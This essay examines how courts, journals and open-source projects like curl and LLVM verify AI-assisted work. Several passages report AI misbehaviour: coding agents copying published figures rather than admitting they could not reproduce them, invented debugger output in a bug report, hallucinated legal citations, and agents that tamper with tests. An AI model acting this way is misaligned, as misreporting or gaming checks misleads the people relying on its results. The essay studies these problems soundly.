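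An opponent can't cross-examine a program. LCJ wanted the October symposium to discuss whether a party can properly test AI evidence at trial when no expert is there to answer questions. Some groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Even so, the committee decided in May 2026 to get more expert advice instead of publishing the revised draft for comment.

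### Lawyers who sign for their citations

Courts have been much firmer about invented citations. A lawyer is responsible for the contents of any document they sign, so a judge does not need a new rule of evidence when a lawyer cites a court decision that a language model made up.

New York now states this duty explicitly for AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule that the state's judges have been able to adopt since 1 June 2026. Under the rule, people who use AI must carefully review their filings and make sure they contain no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they did so, and the court can penalise them if they did not. Ontario has also changed its rules to make people certify their citations.

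A federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute found fictitious citations and misreported rulings in three filings by a California lawyer. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, the judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

This arrangement has advantages that are missing in the case of Ana's recording. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, so the opposing lawyer and the judge can easily repeat the check. They don't have to trust the lawyer who filed the document, and better AI writing cannot add a decision to the court's records. If the citation is false, the court can also penalise a named person, who may lose clients and a professional reputation as well as money.

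Even so, lawyers and others keep filing invented citations. One database that Williams cites had logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI presents as fact. The total does not show whether sanctions work, because it does not include the people who used AI without a mistake. AI use has grown. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Incidents could rise with that growth even if each user became more careful.

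Looking up citations also catches only some mistakes. A real case may not support the lawyer's argument, so someone has to read it. Williams points out that checking a document's contents cannot reveal an important case that the AI left out. To find one, a lawyer has to repeat the research that the AI was supposed to spare them. A lawyer who wants to mislead a court is therefore less likely to be caught leaving out an unfavourable decision than inventing a case.

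The duty is hardest on people without lawyers. Williams reports that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, and for some an AI system is the only help available. Where a judge adopts New York's model rule, people without lawyers have the same duty to check as a lawyer, but may have neither a legal database nor the training to tell whether a case supports their argument. Courts could provide a free tool that checks whether each cited case exists before accepting a filing. This would catch the most obvious inventions at little cost, but an untrained person would still have to judge whether the AI's description of the real cases is accurate.

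## Scientific papers: referees, reproduction packages and reruns

Referees are researchers who read a submitted paper, usually without pay, and advise the journal's editor on whether to publish it. Unlike a judge, who can look up a cited case, a referee has no register to check whether an experiment took place. The burden of finding a fake falls on referees and later readers. Some journals now move part of that burden to authors, by requiring their data and code, or to third parties who rerun the analysis.

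### More papers and fewer willing referees

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Peter Achim of the University of York collects figures on how fast submissions are growing. The publisher Elsevier received 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers that no journal has reviewed yet, received 14% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by an estimated 4–6% a year.

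AI probably explains part of the rise. Achim cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) that researchers who adopted language models then produced 24–89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good prose has become a misleading sign of quality. More sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for human-written manuscripts, but a lower chance for those written with a language model.

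In data from one large submission system, referees accepted 22% of invitations in 2024, down from 43% in 2018. The number of invitations more than doubled over that period, so referees probably agreed to at least as many reviews as before. But an editor who wants two reports now has to send about nine invitations, up from about five. If total refereeing time stays flat while submissions grow by 20% a year, the time available for each paper halves in about four years.

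### Whom a busy reader checks

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what readers do when they cannot check everything. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct result is worth V to the reader, and using an incorrect one does damage D. Checking a paper costs c and always reveals the truth. The reader has three options for each paper:

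- ignore it, which is worth 0
- trust it without checking, which is worth ρV − (1 − ρ)D on average
- check it and use it only if it is correct, which is worth ρV − c on average

Checking is better than ignoring if ρ is above c/V, and better than trusting if ρ is below 1 − c/D. Readers therefore check only authors with middling reputations. The table shows the cut-offs for V = 1 and D = 2.

| Cost of checking | Readers ignore authors below | Readers check authors between | Readers trust authors above |
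|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 or more | 0.67 | Nobody | 0.67 |

If a newcomer's papers are right 40% of the time and a professor's are right 80% of the time, readers check both when the effort of checking is 0.2. When the effort is 0.5, checking the newcomer's papers is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so readers ignore them, including the correct ones. Checking the professor's papers is worth 0.3 and trusting them unchecked is worth 0.4, so readers stop checking them, although one in five is wrong.

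In this model, making papers easier to write raises c, which measures what a reader gives up by checking a paper, even if each check takes as long as before. Authors gain something from every paper, for example because hiring committees count publications, so they write more as writing gets easier. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, so the more papers there are, the more a reader gives up by spending an hour on any one of them. As the effort of writing approaches zero, the number of papers grows without limit while the number that readers check stays the same. The range of authors they check shrinks to a single point, 0.67 in the example, and only reputation decides whether anyone uses a paper.

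AI can also widen the range. With total attention fixed, this happens if and only if the attention needed to check a paper falls by a larger proportion than the effort needed to write one. If AI cuts the effort of writing to a tenth, it must cut the attention needed for a check to less than a tenth. Newcomers would then get readers again, and readers would go back to checking professors' papers.

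Reputation already affects referees who do read the paper. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who sent referees the same manuscript but varied which authors were named. If the only name on the manuscript was that of a Nobel prizewinner, 23% of referees wanted to reject it. That share rose to 48% if the manuscript carried no name, and to 65% if it carried only the name of the prizewinner's junior co-author.

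Authors in Kuhle's model have fixed reputations and do not exploit them. A real researcher whom readers trust without checking could invent a result with almost no immediate risk. In the earlier model's terms, x would be close to zero at publication, and deterrence would depend on a large L and on somebody later finding the fake. A well-known researcher has a lot to lose, which helps, but readers who don't check are unlikely to notice a fake.

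### When the referee is an AI

Editors who run short of referees may ask an AI system to review papers instead. Kuhle considers an AI referee that accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but only a share r of those that disagree. If 100 researchers independently study a yes-or-no question and 80 get it right, but the AI has it wrong, all 20 incorrect papers pass. If r is 0.2, only 16 of the 80 correct papers pass. A reader who asks for a summary of the published work will then find that most papers support the wrong answer, even though nobody used AI to write any of them.

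Papers that copy the AI's answer make this worse. If independent researchers are right with probability q, the majority of accepted papers stays correct only while the share of AI-copied papers among submissions is below

1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

With q = 0.8 and no filter (r = 1), up to 37.5% of papers can copy the AI before its errors take over. With r = 0.5, the limit falls to about 17%, and with r = 0.25 it is zero.

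Kuhle assumes that the AI is no more likely to accept a correct dissenting paper than a mistaken one. That assumption may be fair for a system that judges a paper by how convincing it sounds. An AI referee that reran the analysis should be more likely to accept the correct one, which would raise the limit.

In Kuhle's model, the simplest remedy is to base summaries on a preprint server, where papers appear without review and referees can't filter out dissent. But AI-generated submissions strain preprint servers too. In October 2025, after a surge of them, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review.

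Kuhle objects that arXiv's rule brings back the filter that preprints are supposed to avoid. The objection seems weak for review articles, because they report no new experiments and excluding them withholds no independent evidence. It would be much stronger if arXiv applied the rule to original research. For review articles, arXiv has in effect changed the default from acceptance to rejection, and authors must now first find a journal or conference to vouch for their work.

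### Why a good editor may still lose ground

Readers in Kuhle's model know how reliable each author is. Achim studies a harder case, in which only the researchers know how good their work is. The editor sees a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious it is, and decides in advance how deeply referees should review papers of each scope. Researchers want a deep review because it establishes more of their contribution. Ambitious papers are harder to produce, which discourages weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones.

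Suppose a weak researcher would gain 30 points from the deeper review that an ambitious paper receives, but would lose 40 points to the extra work of producing one instead of a modest paper. The weak researcher submits the modest paper, and the editor can tell weak researchers from strong ones. If AI reduces the loss to 10 points, the weak researcher will submit an ambitious-looking paper too.

The editor has two ways to stop this, and both waste referees' time. One is to demand even broader papers until the extra cost is back to 30, but referees must then work through the additional material. The other is to reduce the gain from imitation to 10 by reviewing ambitious papers less deeply, and modest ones more deeply, than they deserve. Either way, an hour of refereeing contributes less to science. Referees in the model volunteer according to that contribution, so they offer fewer hours, which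 adds to the loss.

Achim proves that once technology has advanced far enough, making research cheaper still never increases the amount of verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor chooses the best possible rule. The decline may level off if the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would never reduce verified knowledge. Society might still benefit overall, because research would cost less to produce.

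The model fits weak research better than fabricated research, because everyone in it benefits from a deeper review, whereas someone who invented the data would prefer a shallow one. It also assumes that AI does not make refereeing easier, though Achim relaxes this when examining remedies.

Tools that check calculations, code or formal proofs would let referees establish more in the same time. Reliable information about quality before the review would also help, as long as researchers cannot manipulate it. Journals could also charge a submission fee that rises with scope. In the example, charging 30 more for an ambitious paper brings the extra cost of imitation back to 40. A flat fee of 30 on every paper would leave the difference at 10, so it would not help separate the researchers. But most journal fees are flat. In a census of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 22.6% charged for submission,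 with a median fee of $143. Submission fees also weigh more heavily on researchers with little money.

Achim also considers a market in which researchers pay for the refereeing time they use. A weak researcher who wanted a deep review would then pay its full cost, and the editor would no longer need to use scope to tell researchers apart. But paying referees by the hour or by the report does not reward them for being careful.

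### What authors can hand over

Authors already do some checking. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Nobody else sees those checks, so journals ask for evidence that others can examine.

| Evidence from the author | What it can expose | What a fabricator can still invent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction package | Results that the code does not produce, and choices that the paper leaves out | The data |
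| Checklist | Steps that an honest author forgot | The answers |
| Preregistration | A hypothesis or analysis that changed after the results came in | Data that fit the plan |

A reproduction package contains the data, code and instructions others need to rerun a study's analysis. Suppose a researcher wants to report that text messages raise voter turnout by three percentage points. An honest researcher has to send thousands of messages and find out who voted, while a fabricator can have an AI system generate a table of 5,000 imaginary voters, with the effect, realistic noise and some missing answers built in, and then analyse it with ordinary code. The fabricator's package will run without errors and match every number in the paper. Reproduction packages fail the test for good evidence from a producer because they are much easier to supply if the claim is false.

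Raw data, the records as they were before cleaning, make forgery somewhat harder. The fabricator has to invent the original survey file, with believable times, abandoned questionnaires and typing errors, and make sure that the cleaning code turns it into the final table. Duplicate rows or impossible dates could reveal the forgery, but the fabricator can run the same tests before submitting. Many authors also don't provide raw data. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Mcmanus and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data. Nearly all the packages contained cleaned data and code for the results, but only about 30% also included the raw data and the cleaning code.

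Authors use checklists to confirm, for example, that they have described their methods in full, and to explain any omissions. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* cites an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference with an AI assistant that reviewed these checklists. It improved compliance, but authors could get past it with made-up justifications. The paper also models researchers who divide their effort between making their work true and making it look good. In the model, they put less effort into truth as checks become rarer and AI helps more with appearances. Past a certain point they put no effort into truth, even if the journal has a good reputation.

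Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Naming a single outcome in advance keeps that probability at 5%. Because AI agents can try many analyses in minutes, a public plan is becoming more useful as a check on honest people who might fool themselves. It doesn't prevent fabrication, since someone who makes up the data can make them fit the plan.

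Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, so that referees do not have to reconstruct the argument. A referee could then go straight to the weakest step. However, constructing a blueprint takes expert judgment, and the diagram cannot show that the underlying evidence is real.

### When other people rerun the study

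A reproduction package is useful only if someone runs it, and many fail for innocent reasons. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) cites a finding that about 74% of shared scripts in R, a programming language for statistics, did not run on a freshly set-up computer. Often the cause is a missing software library or a file path that exists only on the author's machine. If journals treated every failure as a sign of fraud, they would accuse many honest researchers, while a fabricator could avoid suspicion by having an AI agent test the package on a clean computer first.

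The American Economic Association (AEA) employs a data editor to deal with such problems before publication. After a journal conditionally accepts a paper, the data editor's team checks where the data came from, whether others can get them, and whether the code produces the tables and figures. According to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Data Editor*, more than 200 students have helped verify nearly 3,000 manuscripts.

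These checks cost about $750 per article, according to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). Across ten leading economics journals, reproducing a study costs $365 on average. That is little compared with the cost of most research, but rerunning a year's submissions to Elsevier at that price would cost about $1.5 billion, so it makes sense to rerun a paper only after a journal has decided that it wants it.

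Brodeur, Mcmanus and colleagues studied 110 articles as part of a project by the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to recheck published work. More than 85% of the published claims were reproducible with the authors' data and code. The rest had incomplete packages, code that failed, or results that did not match. Teams fixed file paths and missing software and did not count those problems as failures. The journals were among the best in economics and political science, and most had their own data editors, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower.

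The teams also ran robustness tests, which check whether results hold up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. When teams changed how a study measured its outcome, only 45% did, though this figure is based on just 96 estimates. Unlike a simple rerun, these tests can reveal that an author picked the most flattering analysis. They are less useful against invented data, because a fabricator can build in an effect strong enough to survive most reasonable changes to the analysis.

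Teams spent an average of 13 active days on each study, or roughly 100 hours if one person worked eight hours a day. The project involved 347 social scientists, according to *REPRO-Bench* (2025). A plain rerun is much quicker. In an experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 31 of 33 teams of about three people reproduced a few selected results within a seven-hour day. The organisers had already confirmed that those results were reproducible, so the 94% success rate applies only to packages known to work.

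Authors can also go to an outside certifier. Under the CODECHECK scheme, an independent person runs the code behind a paper and issues a certificate. 4TU.ResearchData, a Dutch repository that offers the service, asks authors for the paper, the data and clear instructions. The French non-profit agency cascad offers a similar service. Pérignon (2023), a co-founder of cascad, explains in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* that researchers can obtain a certificate before they submit a paper, as a signal to journals. If the author supplies the data, both kinds of certificate confirm that the results follow from the data, but not that the data are real.

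Checks by journals seem to change what authors do. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI-assisted system to rerun 384 papers published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading political science journals. They estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted transparency rules in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% afterwards. Most failures came from missing or inaccessible materials rather than faulty analysis. There was no reproduction package for 109 papers, and another 24 relied on data that others could not access. Of the remaining 251, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible.

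Xu and Yang think active verification mattered more than requiring authors to deposit files. The rate after the change was 84.4% at the *American Journal of Political Science*, where an outside institute has verified accepted papers since 2015. It was 73.0% at the *American Political Science Review*, which required deposits from 2016 but, by Xu and Yang's account, began verification only around 2021. The uncertainty ranges for the two journals overlap, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Sharing data also became more normal throughout the field in these years, so it is hard to credit any single rule.

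### When AI agents rerun the study

AI agents have become much better at this work. CORE-Bench tested agents in 2024 on reproduction tasks from computer science, social science and medicine, and the best agent completed 19% of the hardest tasks. In the 2024 experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, some teams had to work almost entirely through ChatGPT, without reading the paper or the code themselves. Only 37% of them reproduced the results, compared with 91% of teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 94% of teams without AI.

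The same experiment tested whether teams could find errors in the original code. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, those with an AI assistant 0.74, and those led by AI 0.23. People who delegated part of the reading seem to have noticed less. The AI tools were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of how many errors current models find, but the drop among assisted teams is a reason to test whether people still read the code carefully when an agent offers to do it.

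By June 2026, the best agent could do most reruns alone. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers, with names and titles removed, and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results.

| Agent | Results correct | Papers with every result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% |
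| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% |

Much of the difference came from broken packages. Claude Code repaired every one well enough to produce an answer, while Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. As recently as 2025, the best score was 36.6% on REPRO-Bench, a test in which agents assess whether social science papers are reproducible. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that people had already reproduced three times, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing.

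Without the paper, both agents correctly identified all ten impossible tasks in each of three attempts. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code was right in only 63.3% of attempts and Codex in 90.0%. In the other attempts, they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they could not compute it. A journal that relied on such an agent might receive confirmation of a result that nobody had reproduced.

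Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to explore alternative analyses and choose results close to the published ones. Claude Code then recognised the impossible tasks in 70.0% of attempts and Codex in 60.0%. For Claude Code, the published numbers alone seem to have caused the problem. With only 30 attempts per agent in each condition, small differences mean little, but the overall drop is large enough to matter.

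The AI agents Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on 28 social science studies from CORE-Bench when they could see the titles and authors. With that information removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The titles and authors may have helped the agents recognise some studies and recall or infer the answers.

The obvious precaution is to keep the published results away from whatever does the calculation. Xu and Yang's system partly does this. A language model finds the files, interprets error messages and chooses repairs, but ordinary program code runs the statistics and compares each number with the paper. The system also keeps a complete log that a person can inspect. The median paper took less than ten minutes, and the most complex took up to about an hour. For one study of vote buying in Colombia, the system matched 31 of 35 published numbers in under four minutes. It reported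 the other four as unmatched because the survey file behind them was not in the public package.

An agent can also write the analysis from scratch. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) takes this approach to social science results. An agent that works from the paper's description instead of the author's code will not inherit mistakes in that code, and may reveal that the author used a different method from the one described. It still needs the author's data.

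At ten minutes a paper, journals could rerun every submission that comes with a package before referees spend any time on it. In Kuhle's terms, the effort needed for this part of checking may have fallen faster than the effort needed for writing. But a rerun is a poor way to find fabricated data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers rest on invented data. If 85% of the 980 genuine papers pass the rerun and all 20 fakes do, because their authors tested them first, 853 papers pass and 2.3% of them are fake, slightly more than the original 2%. Journals should still run the check, since it finds mistakes and careless fakes with very little effort, but they should not treat a pass as evidence that the study took place.

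### Data that the author does not control

Detecting invented data requires information that did not come through the author. Some studies can already be checked this way. CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential data, works with cascad to certify papers based on those data. CASD's *Call for projects* explains that the certifier runs the researcher's code on confidential data identified by source, product and version. Because CASD provides the data, a researcher who had invented tax records would be caught when the code ran on the real ones. This check works however good AI becomes at inventing records, as long as the researcher cannot alter CASD's copy.

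TRACE, a project for certifying research computations, would instead certify the original run of an analysis so that nobody has to repeat it. This could save a lot of work, particularly when the data must stay secret. But like a signed photograph of a screen, the certificate could be accurate and still mislead, because it could correctly record that a certain program ran on a certain file even if the data in that file were invented.

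Laboratory experiments and researchers' own surveys usually have no equivalent of CASD. The most direct test is to repeat the study with new participants, which a fabricator cannot prepare for, but this is slow. The *Reproducibility Project: Psychology* took more than five years to repeat 100 studies. A failed repetition also does not prove fraud, because the first result may have been a fluke or the new participants may have differed in some important way. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can help with 39 replication tasks in which they must find the new data themselves. An agent may be able to find a later wave of a public survey, but that would not confirm that a particular laboratory tested the people it said it did.

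Journals could ask for cheaper confirmation that data are real. A survey company could send the raw file of answers it collected straight to the journal, and a hospital or laboratory could confirm how many people took part in a study and when. Someone who fabricated data would then need an accomplice or a forged reply, as with the false confirmations that financial auditors sometimes receive. The journal could make this request for a random sample of accepted papers, so that authors would not know in advance whose data it would trace.

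## AI-written code and bug reports

Software maintainers can check a reported crash by trying to reproduce it on their own copy of the program, a kind of check that journal editors usually cannot make. This should make bug reports one of the easier cases for putting the burden of proof on the producer. The developers of curl, which has an estimated 30 billion installations, have tried several ways of doing this. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, describes most of them on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

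### How curl's bounty ended

In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies and software projects. Over almost seven years, researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. The share of reports that described a real security flaw fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), another of Stenberg's posts, each report occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw. Some members may have only three hours a week for curl.

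One report from May 2025 described an attack using HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts that it included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. The function named as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was invented. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report. A careful maintainer might ask for this kind of evidence, but a language model can write a debugger's output without running anything. Maintainers are safer running a demonstration themselves, on an isolated computer in case it is an attack.

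Stenberg tried to discourage bad reports before he gave up on the bounty. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they lost almost nothing because they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming.

That left the reward, which had ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Submissions fell in February, although Stenberg noted that some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), that obvious slop was still rarer on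 20 March than before payments ended.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the money. Curl changed platforms on almost the same day, which may have put some people off by itself. HackerOne's figures also show that other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Node, had no meaningful rise in reports while curl's were climbing. Many people who sent false reports seem to have believed them, and removing a bounty discourages people who are guessing for money much more than people who think a chatbot has found a flaw.

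### True reports are work too

From March 2026 the reports became much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmation rate at 15–16% and said reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Almost all of them involved AI. He told Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that better tools were the main reason, since HackerOne had changed almost nothing and many projects that don't use it saw the same improvement. In his informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend.

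Soon curl was receiving more than one report a day. On one Thursday in May it received 18, which Stenberg said would have been two months' worth two years earlier. In October the team received about ten a day for several days.

Better reports meant more work for the curl team. In the first half of 2025, it received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, or about one real flaw every ten weeks. It now receives seven a week and confirms 15%, or about one real flaw a week. The team can close a report once somebody has shown that it is false, but after confirming a real flaw, it has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says each report takes hours to days, and better ones take longer. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that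 year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in total.

Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues against the common advice to ignore AI-written reports, saying that the flaws are real and that ignoring them would leave users exposed. Some of curl's developers also sell support contracts that promise secure releases. The team considered dismissing all minor flaws, but under the rules of CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities, a reporter can appeal and have someone else register the flaw. So curl can only partly adopt a rule of rejecting reports by default, even for minor flaws.

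In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find and report a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. An attacker would have needed an unlikely combination of conditions, but it was one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, and ignoring AI-assisted reports would have been a serious mistake. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

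The team refused all reports in July 2026, and the maintainers came back rested, with time to work on features again. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. Flaws remain in the software during a pause, and somebody else may find them.

Curl then sought to share the work by requiring reporters, from 26 October 2026, to post flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before a fix is released. The change seems to have attracted helpers. By 21 November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, its highest total for any year, and many of them had some help from AI. But Stenberg was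 spending more time reviewing their changes, which offset some of the time he had saved on reports.

### What a working demonstration leaves open

Many project policies now ask bug reporters for a reproducer that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be difficult, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". Maintainers can still detect a false claim by running the reproducer and seeing nothing happen, but asking for one no longer does much to limit the number of reports.

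It also says little about whether a bug is dangerous. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

91% of the findings identified a real problem, but the scanner classified only 11% correctly. The one finding that did not identify a real problem had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The 11% is not directly comparable with curl's earlier confirmation rates because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

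Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people use the software. An AI system can try thousands of combinations of curl's options until one triggers a flaw, then supply a reproducer that demonstrates it, even if no application has ever used that combination. The curl project now treats more such findings as ordinary bugs. A project could go further and ask the reporter to trigger the flaw through an existing application. This would be fairly easy for flaws that threaten real users and much harder for others, but it would be unfair to reporters who find a dangerous flaw in a library before any application uses the affected feature.

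### Fees, limits and vouching

Another way to reduce the number of reports is to charge people to submit them. Stenberg has considered this several times and decided against it for now. Taking payments from many countries would be complicated, and somebody would have to handle refunds and disputed charges. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real flaws, and he thinks it would look hostile in a project meant to be open to everyone.

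A fee is harder to evade than a ban, because a person who opens a new account has to pay again. But it would be hard to set. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each one the project accepts. Reporters would break even only if half of their reports were right, and even in curl's good years the average was about 15%. The project would also have to decide whether to refund the fee for the many reports that describe a real bug but not a vulnerability. Refunds would remove much of the deterrent, but keeping the fees would punish people for useful work.

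A limit on submissions is simpler. In October curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time. Stenberg wanted people to finish one change properly before they sent more, and he applied the limit whether or not they used AI. He had noticed contributors pasting long AI-written explanations, and suspected that some did not understand the changes their agents had made. The limit should work well for an enthusiastic person with one account, but someone with ten accounts can still have 20 changes open.

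Some projects require newcomers to find a sponsor. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for. Projects can also share their lists, so a person who has earned trust in one may not have to start again in another. Requiring a sponsor makes disposable accounts much less useful, but a newcomer with a good patch and no contacts may give up.

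Vouching also relies on people who have behaved well continuing to do so. In 2024 a developer discovered a hidden backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. The person responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years making useful contributions and had become a maintainer. Few attackers had that much patience, but an AI agent could do useful work for hundreds of projects at once, which would make it much easier to earn trust before abusing it.

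### Three written policies

The developers of LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted an AI policy in January 2026 after a year of what they called nuisance contributions. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires a human author to attest to the value of each contribution. In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kleckner (2026) proposed the central rule that contributors must read and review everything a language model wrote for them before asking anyone else to.

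QEMU's developers took the opposite approach in June 2025 and decided to decline any contribution they believed contained AI-generated content. Their concern was mainly legal. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and QEMU's developers doubted that anyone could honestly certify this for a language model's output. During the debate at LLVM, Kant (2025) called QEMU's policy "much stricter" but noted that it allows exceptions. The Linux kernel's guidance is closer to LLVM's.

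| | LLVM | Linux kernel | QEMU, as adopted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Allowed after human review | Allowed after human review | Declined, unless the project grants an exception |
| Who answers for it | The contributor, as author | The human submitter, who certifies its legal origin | The contributor, who certifies its legal origin |
| Disclosure | A note naming the tool, for substantial AI content | An "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model version | None needed, since the code is not allowed |
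| Agents acting alone | Not allowed | May not submit anything | Code declined |

QEMU's ban on AI-written code is hard to enforce, because source code rarely carries a usable watermark and a contributor who lies about using AI may never be caught. The ban therefore mostly restricts honest contributors. It could also complicate security reports, since QEMU's Bennée asks reporters to propose a patch, and under the 2025 policy someone who found a bug with AI would have to write the fix without it. However, a project worried about copyright may reasonably prefer a rule that stops most AI code to one that permits all of it.

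LLVM contributors must be ready to answer questions about their work, It's FOSS reports. Reviewers can't see whether a contributor has read the submitted code, but they can ask about it. This test is weaker than it used to be, because a contributor can pass the questions to a chatbot. Stenberg complained that maintainers end up talking to a person who acts as a proxy for a bot. LLVM also forbids using AI on issues set aside for beginners, because those issues are meant to teach.

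The best part of LLVM's policy may be how it handles violations. A maintainer who thinks a patch breaks the policy pastes in LLVM's standard reply that the change needs "additional justification". This takes seconds, and the maintainer doesn't have to prove that an AI wrote the patch. The contributor then has to explain why the patch is worth reviewing or make it smaller and simpler. An honest newcomer with a clumsy patch might get the same reply, but can respond in the same way.

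### Patches that pass the tests

In January 2026, Stenberg was not worried about AI-written pull requests, because curl runs about 200 automated jobs on each one and nobody needs to look at it until those jobs pass. By October, he was complaining about the quality of some of these pull requests. Researchers have measured the gap between code that passes the tests and code that is good enough to merge.

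In 2025, the research group METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix a passing patch.

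METR followed this in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automated tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a bug. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted its results for how strict or inconsistent reviewers can be. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

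Unlike human contributors, the agents in that study had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest dates from late 2025. Today's agents would probably do better. But the result shows why a project should not treat passing tests as sufficient evidence from a contributor. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a patch can pass them while making the code harder to maintain. Some agents also tamper with the tests.

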